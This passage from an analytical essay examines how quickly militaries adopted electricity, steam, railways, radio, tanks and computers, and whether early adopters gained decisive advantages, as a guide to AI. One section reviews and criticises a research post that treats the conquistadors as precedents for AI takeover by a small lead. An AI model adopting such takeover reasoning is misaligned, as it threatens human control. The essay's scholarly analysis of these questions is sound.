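Two of the rows depend on what counts as the same capability, and deciding when a country has mastered a weapon takes more judgement than dating its first test. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 used thermonuclear fuel but got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union tested a two-stage design like the American one only in November 1955. For missiles, the choice of milestone can even change which country came first. The Soviet Union was the first to fly an intercontinental missile, but its forces formally accepted the weapon in January 1960, a few months after the first American Atlas missiles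 went on alert.

The short gaps are compatible with the long averages because the table compares the two strongest states in the world, each with its own programme already under way, while an average over 166 countries includes many that were poor and had no rival to race. The fission bomb shows both patterns. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, but the seven states that openly followed the United States, from the Soviet Union to North Korea in 2006, took 27 years on average. That average excludes countries that never built a bomb.

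The lags also have different starting points. Comin and Hobijn measure from the invention, so their lag includes the leader's own delay, such as the 25 years the United States took to adopt steamships. The arms-race table starts when the leader succeeds and, in five of its six rows, stops at the follower's first success, long before wide adoption. The table's gaps therefore estimate the lead rather than the window of advantage.

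Secrecy adds an error of unknown size. Israel has never acknowledged a nuclear test, so it is missing from the 27-year average. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised a form of public-key encryption. American academics independently published it in 1977, and Britain did not disclose his work until 1997, so anyone compiling dates from open sources in those two decades would have credited the United States.

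### From economic data to the battlefield

If civilian technology matters for war, richer and more productive states should fight better. In *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, which Ding and Dafoe cite, Beckley (2010) found that such states do fight better, soldier for soldier.

Beckley challenged studies that explain military skill by politics and society. One of them, Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, attributed the success of democracies in war largely to better human capital, harmonious relations between officers and civilian leaders, and Western culture. Beckley objected that the states with these traits are also among the richest, so wealth might explain their success instead. When he controlled for economic development, culture and human capital no longer had a significant effect, and democracy seemed to make armies fight worse.

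Beckley's result supports the idea that a strong civilian economy makes an army more effective, but it doesn't isolate the effect of technology. Besides newer machines, developed states have better roads, better-fed recruits and more money for training. They also tend to stay developed for a long time, so comparing richer and poorer sides cannot show how soon a newly adopted technology helps in battle.

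*Measuring Military Effectiveness* (Cochran and Long, 2017) describes HERO/CDB-90, a widely used dataset of battle outcomes, as problematic. It presents an alternative dataset covering wars with more than two participants between 1816 and 1990. The new dataset gives each state's loss-exchange ratio, which compares the casualties it inflicted with those it suffered. This ratio is a fair measure of fighting skill, but not of decisive advantage.

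Simple measures of military strength are worse at predicting who wins. Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, looked at conflicts between great powers over 160 years and found that the side that spent more on its military won only six of nine. Nine cases are too few to settle much, since random guessing would pick at least six winners about a quarter of the time. But they give no reason to treat a lead in spending as a decisive advantage.

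The index of national capability that political scientists use most combines military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state could computerise its whole army and leave all six almost unchanged. J Andrés Gannon's dataset on the distribution of military capabilities (2023) suits this question better because it counts the equipment that countries held, by type, from 1970 to 2014. A researcher could use it to date when a country acquired a class of weapon and to compare the size of its stock with a rival's. But the series starts too late to cover the adoption of steam, electricity or the first military computers, and it doesn't show whether crews could use the equipment they had.

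None of these datasets records when an advantage became decisive, and those who hold it may not know either. Before the 1991 Gulf War, analysts used the best methods available to predict casualties. According to Beckley, the most accurate forecast overestimated American losses by a factor of three, the next best by a factor of six, and most by more than a factor of ten. The American-led coalition already had its advantage over Iraq when the forecasts were made, but learned its size only by fighting.

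## Electricity in the armed forces, 1870 to 1945

No dataset records how armed forces took up electricity, so Ding and Dafoe pieced the dates together from trade journals, archives and the writings of officers who installed the equipment. They conclude that electricity took decades to transform armed forces and that it favoured those whose countries had a strong electrical industry. The first conclusion depends heavily on which dates are chosen as the start and end of the transformation, and the second rests mainly on a comparison of Britain with Russia.

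### Why electricity, and why the submarine

Ding and Dafoe chose electricity because economists treat it as the model general-purpose technology, people often compare AI to it, and historians had written little about its military effects. They compare electricity with the submarine because a single case cannot separate the effect of a general-purpose technology from everything else that was happening in navies around 1900. Navies had the same officers and the same rivals for both technologies, so neither the officers' culture nor the state of military competition can explain a difference in how the two spread.

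Electricity and submarines are not fully independent cases, since a submerged submarine ran on batteries and an electric motor. The article's *Supplementary Appendix* treats this as evidence of electricity's breadth, because electricity improved submarines but not the reverse. That is fair, but the dependence also means that a navy with weak electrical suppliers would have had some trouble with both.

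### Searchlights, radio and guns

The French used searchlights in 1870 to light up the Prussian army besieging Paris. Ding and Dafoe report in their preprint that other armies and navies quickly adopted them too.

Radio took longer. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British equipped a fleet with wireless telegraphs in 1900. Navies first used radio in war in 1904–05, when Russia fought Japan. By 1914 the Royal Navy had a "patchy global network" of radio communication. Aircraft began carrying radios between 1916 and 1918, with very poor results. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

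The Royal Navy introduced electric firing for its guns in the early 1870s. The larger change was director firing, in which one officer aims a ship's main guns together and fires them with a single trigger, using ranges calculated in a central station. According to the article, about half the British battle fleet had it by 1914. That figure is rough, because the *Supplementary Appendix* gives half the fleet in one place and a third of British dreadnoughts in another.

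### Why the US Navy took fifteen years

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Ding and Dafoe blame senior officers, who saw radio as a threat to their authority on board. Captains at sea had always made their own decisions, but radio let Washington send them orders. The navy's first civilian radio expert, quoted in Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), recalled that captains often had the set shut down and told operators not to acknowledge calls from shore.

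Resistance was only part of the problem. The navy rejected the terms offered by Marconi, the leading radio company, as monopolistic. According to Howeth, it then spent two years in "watchful waiting" for better equipment. Installation went quickly after that, and by the summer of 1907 every surface vessel had a set. But the fleet hardly used radio to manoeuvre. Officers could watch a flag signal go up and see that the other ships had understood it, which they could not do with radio, and most believed gunfire would soon wreck the antennas. Nobody in the fleet controlled who transmitted or when, and operators passed the time sending personal messages ashore.

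The officers also had good reason to distrust the equipment. During an exercise in 1906, the cruiser *Maryland* sent one message to a neighbouring ship twelve times, repeating each word three times, and got no acknowledgement. The admiral in command concluded that scouting ships could not count on radio. Naval, commercial and amateur stations crowded around the same frequency. Howeth explains that no firm could legally use all the worthwhile patents. In 1907 the navy ordered 26 radiotelephones from the inventor Lee De Forest and gave him forty days to make them. The fleet never used them as intended, and the navy then went without radiotelephones until 1917.

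In an account of the Naval Communication Service, Bryant (1919) agreed that for several years the navy had developed equipment without a plan for using it. He made an exception for tactical work in the Atlantic Fleet, where he thought radio had improved greatly.

This history supports Horowitz's theory about organisations at least as well as Ding and Dafoe's about industry. The United States had a large electrical industry, yet its navy had radios on every surface ship about seven years before it used them fully. Civilian industry also did not always lead. Pocock (1988), in *The Early British Radio Industry*, describes the Royal Navy as the Marconi company's main customer and main source of practical technical information, so the navy helped to build the industry it later relied on.

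### Electricians and factories

The evidence that armed forces depended on civilian industry is stronger for skilled people than for radio sets. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. Even the leading armed forces relied on volunteer technical reserves through that war. The US Army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, but the cost of running separate systems eventually led it to adopt the civilian standard.

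Ding and Dafoe also searched more than 8,000 appeals against conscription in the English county of Middlesex. They found 58 from men with "electrical" in their occupation, 8 with "chemical", 7 with "steel" and none with "submarine". They take this as a sign that Britain's war effort depended unusually heavily on civilian electricians. This evidence is thin because the counts aren't adjusted for how many men in Middlesex worked in each trade. A county with few steelworks would produce few appeals from steelworkers, however much the army needed steel.

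Electricity also affected war indirectly, through factories. The preprint cites the economic historian Warren Devine's finding that electric motors' share of the horsepower installed in US manufacturing rose from just under 5 percent in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919. Once owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors, mass production became easier. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. In the Second World War, American industry built over 250,000, more than Britain and Germany combined.

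These totals don't isolate the contribution of electricity, because the United States also had more workers, more raw materials and factories beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Germany had electrified quickly too. Electric power rose from 20 to 76 percent of its manufacturing horsepower between 1907 and 1933, a pace the preprint calls similar to the American one. Ding and Dafoe say Germany absorbed the new systems less efficiently. That may be right, but it attributes the advantage to organising production well rather than to having electricity, which leaves little room for a simple link between electrification and victory.

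### Russia and Britain

Russia had several isolated successes with military electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school in 1877, and it jammed Japanese ships' radios in 1904. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian factories could not make replacements. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

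This weakness contributed to the Russian defeat at Tannenberg in 1914. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a handful of manual Morse machines. The Russians also didn't know how to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders. Germany captured 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe quote George Back, a US Army signals chief, and the historian George Thompson, who attribute the defeat largely to an almost total lack of signal communication.

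Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any special role for electricity. Ding and Dafoe try to rule this out by looking at submarines. Russia launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912, and its best boats matched foreign ones. In the Baltic, Russian *Bars*-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank fifteen in total. Ding and Dafoe conclude that Russia was less far behind Britain in submarines than in electricity, because a submarine force needed only a narrow group of specialists.

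The quality of the boats supports Ding and Dafoe, but the number of boats supports them less clearly. The *Supplementary Appendix* counts 77 British submarines in 1913 and 16 Russian ones, almost five to one (the article credits Russia with 18 before the war). Ding and Dafoe do not measure the two gaps on a common scale, so "smaller" is a judgement. Russian submarines also depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines, a shortage the article attributes to Russia's electrical weakness. The comparison makes general poverty a less convincing explanation but does not rule it out.

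### Death rays and radar

Contemporaries expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons. In 1889 a trade journal imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and in 1896 another publication forecast destructive rays. A 1911 magazine article described a war in 1950 in which invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores and guns would be as obsolete as the bow. Specialists could also underestimate electricity's military uses. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, spent his career promoting electricity at sea, yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

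In the 1930s, rumours of a German death ray prompted the British Air Ministry to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought such a weapon unlikely and was working instead on detecting objects by radio. The inquiry led to radar, which locates aircraft and ships by the radio waves they reflect. Hertz had discovered in 1888 that radio waves could be reflected, but radar did not play a large part in war until the 1940s.

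During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on anything else. By one estimate, Allied countermeasures made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 percent less effective. That figure comes from American interrogations of German gun operators and radar scientists, so it is expert opinion rather than a measurement. Both sides used radar, and the Allied advantage came from staying ahead in the technology.

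### How long the lag was

The dates below are Ding and Dafoe's, and the last two columns are simple subtraction.

| Application | Enabling discovery | First equipped | Wide adoption | Years from discovery | Years from first equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval radio | 1888 | 1900 | 1914 | 26 | 14 |
| Aircraft radio | 1888 | 1916–18 | 1938 | 50 | 20–22 |
| Electric firing of naval guns | 1886 | Early 1870s | 1914 | 28 | About 40 |
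| Electric miniguns | 1886 | 1950s | 1960s | About 80 | About 10 |

The late examples make adoption look slower than it was. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, so aeroplanes did not exist for the first fifteen years of aircraft radio's fifty-year lag. The minigun, a fast-firing electric machine gun, became common within about a decade of its development, so its eighty-year lag shows that engineers kept finding new uses for electricity, not that armies were slow to adopt them. The row on naval guns has another problem, because electric firing began before the 1886 motor that Ding and Dafoe list as its enabling innovation, and the 1914 figure refers to director firing, a more demanding system than the one introduced in the 1870s.

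The contrast between electricity and the submarine also depends on the starting point. Ding and Dafoe call the submarine's delay short because the US Navy introduced the *Holland*, usually considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. Those thirteen years are close to the fourteen that naval radio took from first equipment to wide adoption. Electricity looks much slower only when its delay is measured from a laboratory discovery. The *Supplementary Appendix* acknowledges that someone built a working submarine in 1776 and that the supporting technologies advanced in the 1860s, but it measures the submarine's delay from the late nineteenth century. A single electrical application could therefore spread about as fast as the submarine, but electricity had many more applications, which arrived one after another for decades.

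The end date is also a choice. Ding and Dafoe end the transformation when a technology has spread across a wide range of military applications, and they place that point for electricity in the Second World War. There is a good case for that date. Britain created a corps for electrical and mechanical repair in 1942, and it had 158,000 officers and men by May 1945. A first-class British warship of the 1880s carried three dynamos with a combined output of 48 kilowatts, while a single generator on its successors after 1945 could produce 1,000. But the transformation lasted about 75 years if it is measured from the dynamo of 1866 to the Second World War, and only 28 if it is measured from the transformer of 1886 to the British fleet of 1914.

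Ding and Dafoe forecast that AI's slow period could last until around the 2050s. If AI instead took 26 years, as naval radio did, the period would end in the late 2030s, counting from the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

### Whether electricity ever gave a decisive edge

The case study offers no clear example of a state that turned wide adoption of electricity into a decisive advantage. Britain equipped a fleet with radio in 1900, before the US Navy had bought its first sets in quantity. Yet by Ding and Dafoe's dates, both navies used radio widely by about 1914, so Britain's early start gave it little or no period of advantage over the Americans. Britain's lead over Russia was much larger, but the two fought on the same side in the First World War. Germany exploited Russia's weakness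 in radio at Tannenberg, but Russia stayed in the war for another three years.

British signals intelligence in the First World War has a better claim to have been a decisive advantage. It tracked German ships and submarines by their radio traffic, and many later judged it the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats in that war. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico, and its release helped bring the United States into the war. These were large gains from a few stations and a small staff. But Germany also had an excellent electrical industry, and Britain was able to impose terms on it only with the help of several allies, after four years of war and hundreds of thousands of deaths.

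In 1945 the United States combined mass production with advanced radar and imposed terms on major rivals. By then its first dynamos were more than sixty years old, and its enemies also had electrified factories and radar. Electricity helped the Americans win, but so did their oil, their population and the Soviet army. It is also hard to isolate electricity's contribution to Prussia's defeat of France in 1870–71, because the efficient telegraph service that sped up mobilisation worked together with railways and a well-trained general staff.

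## Wars in which an early adopter won quickly

Steamships, railways, motor vehicles and computers each played a visible part in at least one lopsided war. Britain used steam gunboats against China in 1840–42, Prussia used railways against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, Germany combined engines and radio in 1940, and an American-led coalition used computers and precision weapons against Iraq in 1991. Electricity helped armed forces for decades, but no state won a quick victory that clearly depended on it.

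These wars are famous because the early adopter won. They show that a quick victory is possible but not how often early adopters achieve one, since this selection excludes those that lost or gained nothing.

### Steamers on the Yangtze

Steamships had been in use for more than thirty years when Britain took them to war in China. Robert Fulton's steamer ran from New York to Albany in 1807, the first steamer reached India in 1825, and regular Atlantic crossings began in 1838 (Greatrex 1998, *Comparative Perspectives upon the Introduction of Western Steamship Technology*). Engines were still so unreliable that ocean-going steamers carried a full set of sails. The first steamship in China was the *Forbes*, which towed a sailing ship to Lintin, an island near Canton, in 1830, according to *Early Steamships Connected with China* (1973).

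The First Opium War began after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton in 1839. Britain was already far stronger at sea without steam. In November 1839, two British sailing frigates fought 29 Chinese vessels. According to MIT's Visualizing Cultures history project, one British sailor was wounded and at least 15 Chinese were killed. The British fleet that arrived in June 1840 had 48 ships, but only four were armed steamers.

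More steamers followed, including the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that needed only six feet of water when fully loaded. It became famous for blowing up a war junk with a rocket in its first battle, in January 1841, but its everyday work probably mattered more. The *Nemesis* and similar steamers landed troops, entered shallow rivers and towed the big sailing warships within range of Chinese forts whatever the wind or tide.

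These abilities were most valuable in the last campaign, when the British went up the Yangtze. On 21 July 1842 they captured Chinkiang, 150 miles from the sea, where the Grand Canal meets the river, and could now stop the grain and salt moving between south and north China. In August they brought Nanking within range of their guns, and the Qing government ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and agreed to pay an indemnity.

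An 1847 report to the British government counted 69 British dead in combat and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. Disease killed many more of the British, including 448 in hospital in the second half of 1840 alone.

It is hard to know how much of this result came from steam, because the Qing government also handled the war badly. Lin Zexu, the commissioner in charge at Canton, reported his defeat of November 1839 as a great victory. The emperor believed him and grasped the threat only when British ships approached Peking in August 1840. In May 1841 about 10,000 villagers near Canton attacked the British and surrounded a detachment of Indian troops, but senior officials dispersed the villagers because they feared the main British army.

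China got its first steamship thirteen years after the treaty. Gong (2017), in *China's First Steamship Paoushun*, identifies it as a former opium carrier that Ningbo merchants bought and that entered their harbour in July 1855. The government set up modern shipyards and arsenals only in the 1860s, after another war with Britain and a huge civil war. The court already knew of the idea of steam power. Wang (2022), in *Discovering Steam Power in China, 1828–1865*, describes a model steam carriage that Jesuits made there in the 1670s. In *蒸汽推動的歷史* (2009), Wang emphasises that China had no tradition of machine tools or technical drawing, which engine builders needed.

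The need to import tools cannot by itself explain China's delay in mastering steam, because Japan also had to import them and mastered it sooner, starting in 1851. Greatrex credits samurai who saw Western science as essential to national independence, and thinks confidence in their own tradition held Chinese officials back. The theory that threatened states copy fastest fits Japan better than China, which delayed even though it had just lost a war.

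Britain was still far from adopting steam widely when it won the First Opium War in 1842. The Royal Navy converted its battleships to steam only in the 1850s, so it won the war with a handful of steamers that did a few jobs well.

### Railways and the Prussian general staff

Prussia won two wars with the help of railways, although it was not the first to have them. Its first line opened in 1838, after those of Britain, France and Bavaria. Other states also moved large forces by rail before Prussia did. In 1850 Austria moved 75,000 men towards the frontier by train during a crisis in which Prussia backed down. In 1859, when France fought Austria in Italy, French railways carried about 600,000 men and nearly 130,000 horses in three months. The troops often arrived before their tents, food and ammunition. France still won, so its army had little reason to reorganise.

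Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, had his officers plan mobilisation around railway timetables. In 1866 Prussia used five lines to carry 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 vehicles to the frontier in 21 days. Austria had only one main line to the front. On 3 July, less than three weeks after the fighting began, the Prussians defeated the main Austrian army at Königgrätz in Bohemia. Austria signed a peace treaty in August.

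Railways and the telegraph were less useful once the armies had crossed the frontier. Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977) describes nearly 18,000 tons of supplies stuck on the lines behind the Prussian advance. Moltke had directed the opening moves by telegraph from Berlin, but the order that brought his Second Army to Königgrätz went by mounted messenger. Prussia also had a breech-loading rifle that fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader, and Austria had to keep a second army in the south to fight Prussia's ally, Italy.

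In 1870 Prussia and the other German states repeated the method on a larger scale. According to Michael Howard's *The Franco-Prussian War* (1961), they mobilised 1,183,000 men in eighteen days and carried 462,000 of them to the French frontier. France had planned to assemble 385,000 men there but had fewer than 250,000 by the end of July. It sent regiments to the front while their reservists were still travelling to distant depots. Some reservists living in northern France had to collect their equipment in Algeria before going to the front. By 2 September the Germans had trapped one French army in Metz and captured another at Sedan, along with Emperor Napoleon III.

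Neither side in the Franco-Prussian War had better weapons overall, since the French infantry had the better rifle and the Prussians had the better artillery. France had been the first to use railways for war on a large scale, but Prussia reorganised around them more quickly and had overtaken France within eleven years.

The war continued after Sedan, as a new republican government raised fresh armies and refused to give up territory. Paris held out until January 1871, and France signed the final treaty in May. In 1866, Prussia had taken no Austrian land for itself and signed a peace treaty within ten weeks. How long a settlement takes therefore depends on the terms as well as the size of the military advantage.

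Other states copied parts of the Prussian system within a few years. Austria-Hungary introduced general conscription in 1868, France in 1872 and Russia in 1874. Japan set up its own general staff in 1878, while Britain, which relied on its navy, waited until the early twentieth century. By 1914 France could mobilise about as fast as Germany. Germany still kept Alsace and part of Lorraine until 1918, so its gains lasted much longer than its brief military advantage.

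### Tanks and radio in 1940

When Germany attacked in the west in 1940, the Allies had more tanks. Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (1995) counts about 2,400 German tanks against some 4,200 Allied ones, and many of the French tanks had thicker armour. Britain had first used tanks in 1916, and the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to own any in 1919.

Germany organised the same technologies differently. From 1935 it grouped its tanks into armoured divisions with their own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. Nearly every German tank had at least a radio receiver, so a commander could redirect a unit while it was moving. France spread many of its tanks among the infantry, and many had no radio. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, had no radio at his headquarters. Yet only about one German division in ten was armoured or motorised, while the rest of the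 army marched and used horses to pull its guns.

Germany attacked on 10 May. Its armoured divisions crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

The plan could easily have failed. It sent most of the armour through the Ardennes, a hilly forest with few roads, where some 40,000 vehicles formed enormous traffic jams. Allied bombers could have done great damage there, but French commanders did not take reports of the columns seriously enough. At Sedan, French artillery destroyed 81 of one division's 96 assault boats. The next morning, the main local counterattack started hours late, and by then German tanks had crossed the river. On 17 May Hitler was so worried about the exposed flanks that he backed a halt to the advance.

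Germany had earlier planned to put its main effort in Belgium, where the Allies expected it, but changed the plan after a German aircraft carrying some of the documents crashed there in January 1940. Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* (2000) that France would almost certainly not have fallen if its leaders had anticipated the Ardennes attack. If he is right, tanks and radio better explain how fast the Germans exploited a French mistake than why Germany won.

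Rivals quickly copied Germany's way of using tanks. The United States created its Armored Force in July 1940, within weeks of France's collapse. The Soviet Union had broken up its largest tank formations in 1939 and began rebuilding them in the summer of 1940. Germany destroyed most of the rebuilt formations in 1941, but in November 1942 Soviet tank forces helped surround a German army at Stalingrad. Germany's advantage had been decisive against France but not against Britain, which its tanks couldn't reach, and its settlement with France lasted only four years.

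### Computers and precision weapons in 1991

Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, and American aircraft began dropping laser-guided bombs on Vietnam in 1968. In the Gulf War, 44 years after the transistor, precision weapons still made up fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used. The US Army had also spent the years since the Vietnam War rebuilding its training. From the early 1980s it sent units to the National Training Center in the California desert to fight mock battles against a resident force that played the enemy.

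In the 1991 Gulf War, 795,000 coalition troops defeated an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost 240 killed, according to Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland or France in 1939–40. At 73 Easting, one cavalry troop with nine tanks and twelve lighter Bradley fighting vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites the war as a precedent for what a lead in advanced AI could do.

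Biddle rejects the usual explanations for these figures. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and he estimates that between 600 and 2,000 fought back, so bombing does not explain the result. Nor do the newest American tanks, because the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did while mostly driving 1960s models without thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust. Iraqi incompetence is not enough by itself either, because earlier armies had suffered many times the losses while beating badly trained opponents.

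His own explanation is that advanced technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, parked their tanks behind piles of loose sand. The piles revealed their positions on the flat desert and could not stop a tank round. Their outposts sent no warning. After weeks of air raids, many crews seem to have mistaken the first shots of the ground attack for more bombing and run from their tanks to shelters.

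The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, and the US Army recreated the battle of 73 Easting in a computer simulation and changed its conditions. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| US thermal sights | US control of the air | Iraqi positions | Iraqi outposts give warning | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Poor | No | 2 (historical conditions) |
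| Yes | Yes | Poor | Yes | About 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Good | No | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | Good | Yes | Almost 50 |
| No | Yes | Poor | No | 16 |
| No | Yes | Poor | Yes | 39 |
| No | No | Poor | No | 40 |

The Americans lost almost 50 vehicles when they had all their technology but the Iraqis made neither mistake, compared with 40 when they lacked thermal sights and control of the air but the Iraqis made both. The Americans could see much further than the Iraqis in that day's sandstorm, but a properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees a target, so the Americans would have had nothing to shoot at until they were close enough for the Iraqis to see them too. In a further run, the Americans kept their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American formation was more spread out, as a badly trained unit's might have been. American losses rose to more than 25.

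Only the first row can be checked against a real outcome, and all the rows concern one battle in open desert. Biddle cites as support the National Training Center, where American units with modern tanks usually lost to a resident force that simulated older Soviet tanks. But that force fought on the same ground all year, so its record reflects local knowledge as well as skill. Skill and technology are also hard to separate, because the center used lasers and computers to record who hit whom, and so part of the American soldiers' skill came from the same general-purpose technology as their weapons.

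Biddle explains why the coalition's losses were low, not why it won. The coalition would probably have retaken Kuwait from a competent army too, but perhaps with more losses than its governments would have accepted. In that case, its advantage might not have been decisive under the definition used here. In *Military Power*, Biddle later extended his argument about skill and technology to other wars.

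Rivals were slow to catch up. China rewrote its military strategy in 1993 to prepare for high-technology wars. Russia first fired long-range conventional cruise missiles in combat in Syria in 2015, 24 years after the United States used them against Iraq.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

Some writers on AI use much older conquests to argue that a small lead can be enough. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror does not need to be stronger than everyone else combined before starting.

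Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, by 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks all three had better technology, but not much better. He attributes the rest of their success to strategic and diplomatic skill, which came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century.

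Matthew Barnett, replying to the post, argued that disease explains the American conquests better. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett cited an estimate that between 60 and 90 percent of the Inca population died within a few years, and doubted that a society could organise a defence after such a loss. Kokotajlo answered that even a tenth of the population would have hopelessly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that Afonso won without any epidemic. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three histories. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he also said the reading had not changed his overall opinion.

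Kokotajlo also points out that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox struck. But the Aztecs then drove Cortés out of the capital in mid-1520, inflicting heavy losses, and the epidemic came between that defeat and his victory. The order of events therefore doesn't show that he could have won without the epidemic.

Cortés's reliance on local allies further weakens the argument. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. He needed skill to win those allies, but he could do so only because the Aztecs had so many enemies. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war, and Spain did not complete its control until 1572.

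Kokotajlo denies that he picked three lucky cases, since he knows of few failures, but some expeditions did fail badly. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four members of the expedition are known to have survived. Afonso himself failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513.

The technical lead was also substantial in the Americas. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel, horses or guns, all of which people in Europe and Asia had spent centuries learning to use in war. Around the Indian Ocean the lead was modest, apart from ships and naval guns, and Afonso took a chain of ports there rather than an empire. The three cases therefore offer little evidence that a small lead alone can bring down a large state.

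### Preparation, organisation and weak opponents

| War | Technology available | Victor's preparation begins | First attack to agreed terms | Rivals copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against China | 1807, Fulton's steamboat | 1839, launch of *Nemesis* | June 1840 to August 1842 | 1855, first Chinese steamship; 1860s, state shipyards |
| Prussia against Austria | 1825, first public steam railway | 1857, Moltke heads the general staff | June to August 1866 | 1868, Austrian conscription |
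| Prussia against France | 1825 | 1857 | July 1870 to May 1871 | 1872, French conscription; 1878, Japanese general staff |
| Germany against France | 1886, motor car; 1888, radio waves | 1935, first armoured divisions | May to June 1940 | 1940, US Armored Force; 1942, Soviet success at Stalingrad |
| US-led coalition against Iraq | 1947, transistor | 1973, US Army begins to rebuild its training | January to April 1991 | 1993, new Chinese strategy; 2015, Russian cruise missiles in Syria |

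The wars ended 35 to 54 years after the technology first became available, but only 3 to 18 years after the victor began preparing. The second range is rough, because one could date German preparation from the infantry tactics of 1918 rather than the armoured divisions of 1935. Still, it suggests that a state can turn a technology into military advantage in years rather than decades if civilian industry has already made it reliable and the armed forces know what they want from it.

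In three of the four groups of cases, the victor won before adopting the technology widely. Steamers were a small part of the British fleet, motorised divisions a small part of the German army, and guided weapons a small part of the American bombing. Only Prussia used its technology to move nearly the whole army. In the other three, a window of advantage measured from wide adoption would therefore start too late. A leader can gain an edge earlier by concentrating the technology it has on the task where it matters most.

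Reorganisation mattered more than being first. Prussia and Germany beat rivals that had the same machines, and in some respects better ones, because they had organised their staffs, timetables and divisions around those machines. This fits Horowitz's emphasis on organisation. It fits less well with theories in which a state's civilian industry decides the outcome, since France was an industrial country in both 1870 and 1940.

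Problems on the losing side also made the victories quicker. China's emperor received false reports, Austria fought on two fronts, France mobilised in confusion in 1870 and sent its best armies to the wrong place in 1940, and Iraq failed to dig in its tanks. None of the victors could have counted on all this.

In June 1859, during its second war with China, Britain sent a squadron of steam gunboats to attack the Taku forts, which guarded the river route to Peking. China still had no steam navy, but its commanders had strengthened the forts, blocked the river and hidden their guns. The British withdrew after losing several gunboats and more than 400 men killed or wounded. They returned a year later with the French and a much larger army, and took the forts.

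## The American nuclear monopoly and other leads that brought no dominance

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy, and it had used the bombs to destroy two Japanese cities three days apart. Even this lead, the one most likely to bring dominance, did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe, blockading the western half of Berlin and building its own bomb.

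Nuclear weapons are not a general-purpose technology. They have one use, and no economy has to reorganise around them, so the American monopoly is not evidence of how long steam, electricity or AI takes to spread through an armed force. But a narrow weapon should be quicker to adopt than a general-purpose technology, and the US Air Force was still struggling to use nuclear weapons after three years. The monopoly is also the clearest example of a government that held a weapon its rival could not match and had to decide what to demand with it.

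### Bombs, bombers and crews

The official totals below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists higher totals.

| Year | Bombs, official total | Combined yield (megatons) | Bombs, Gartner's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
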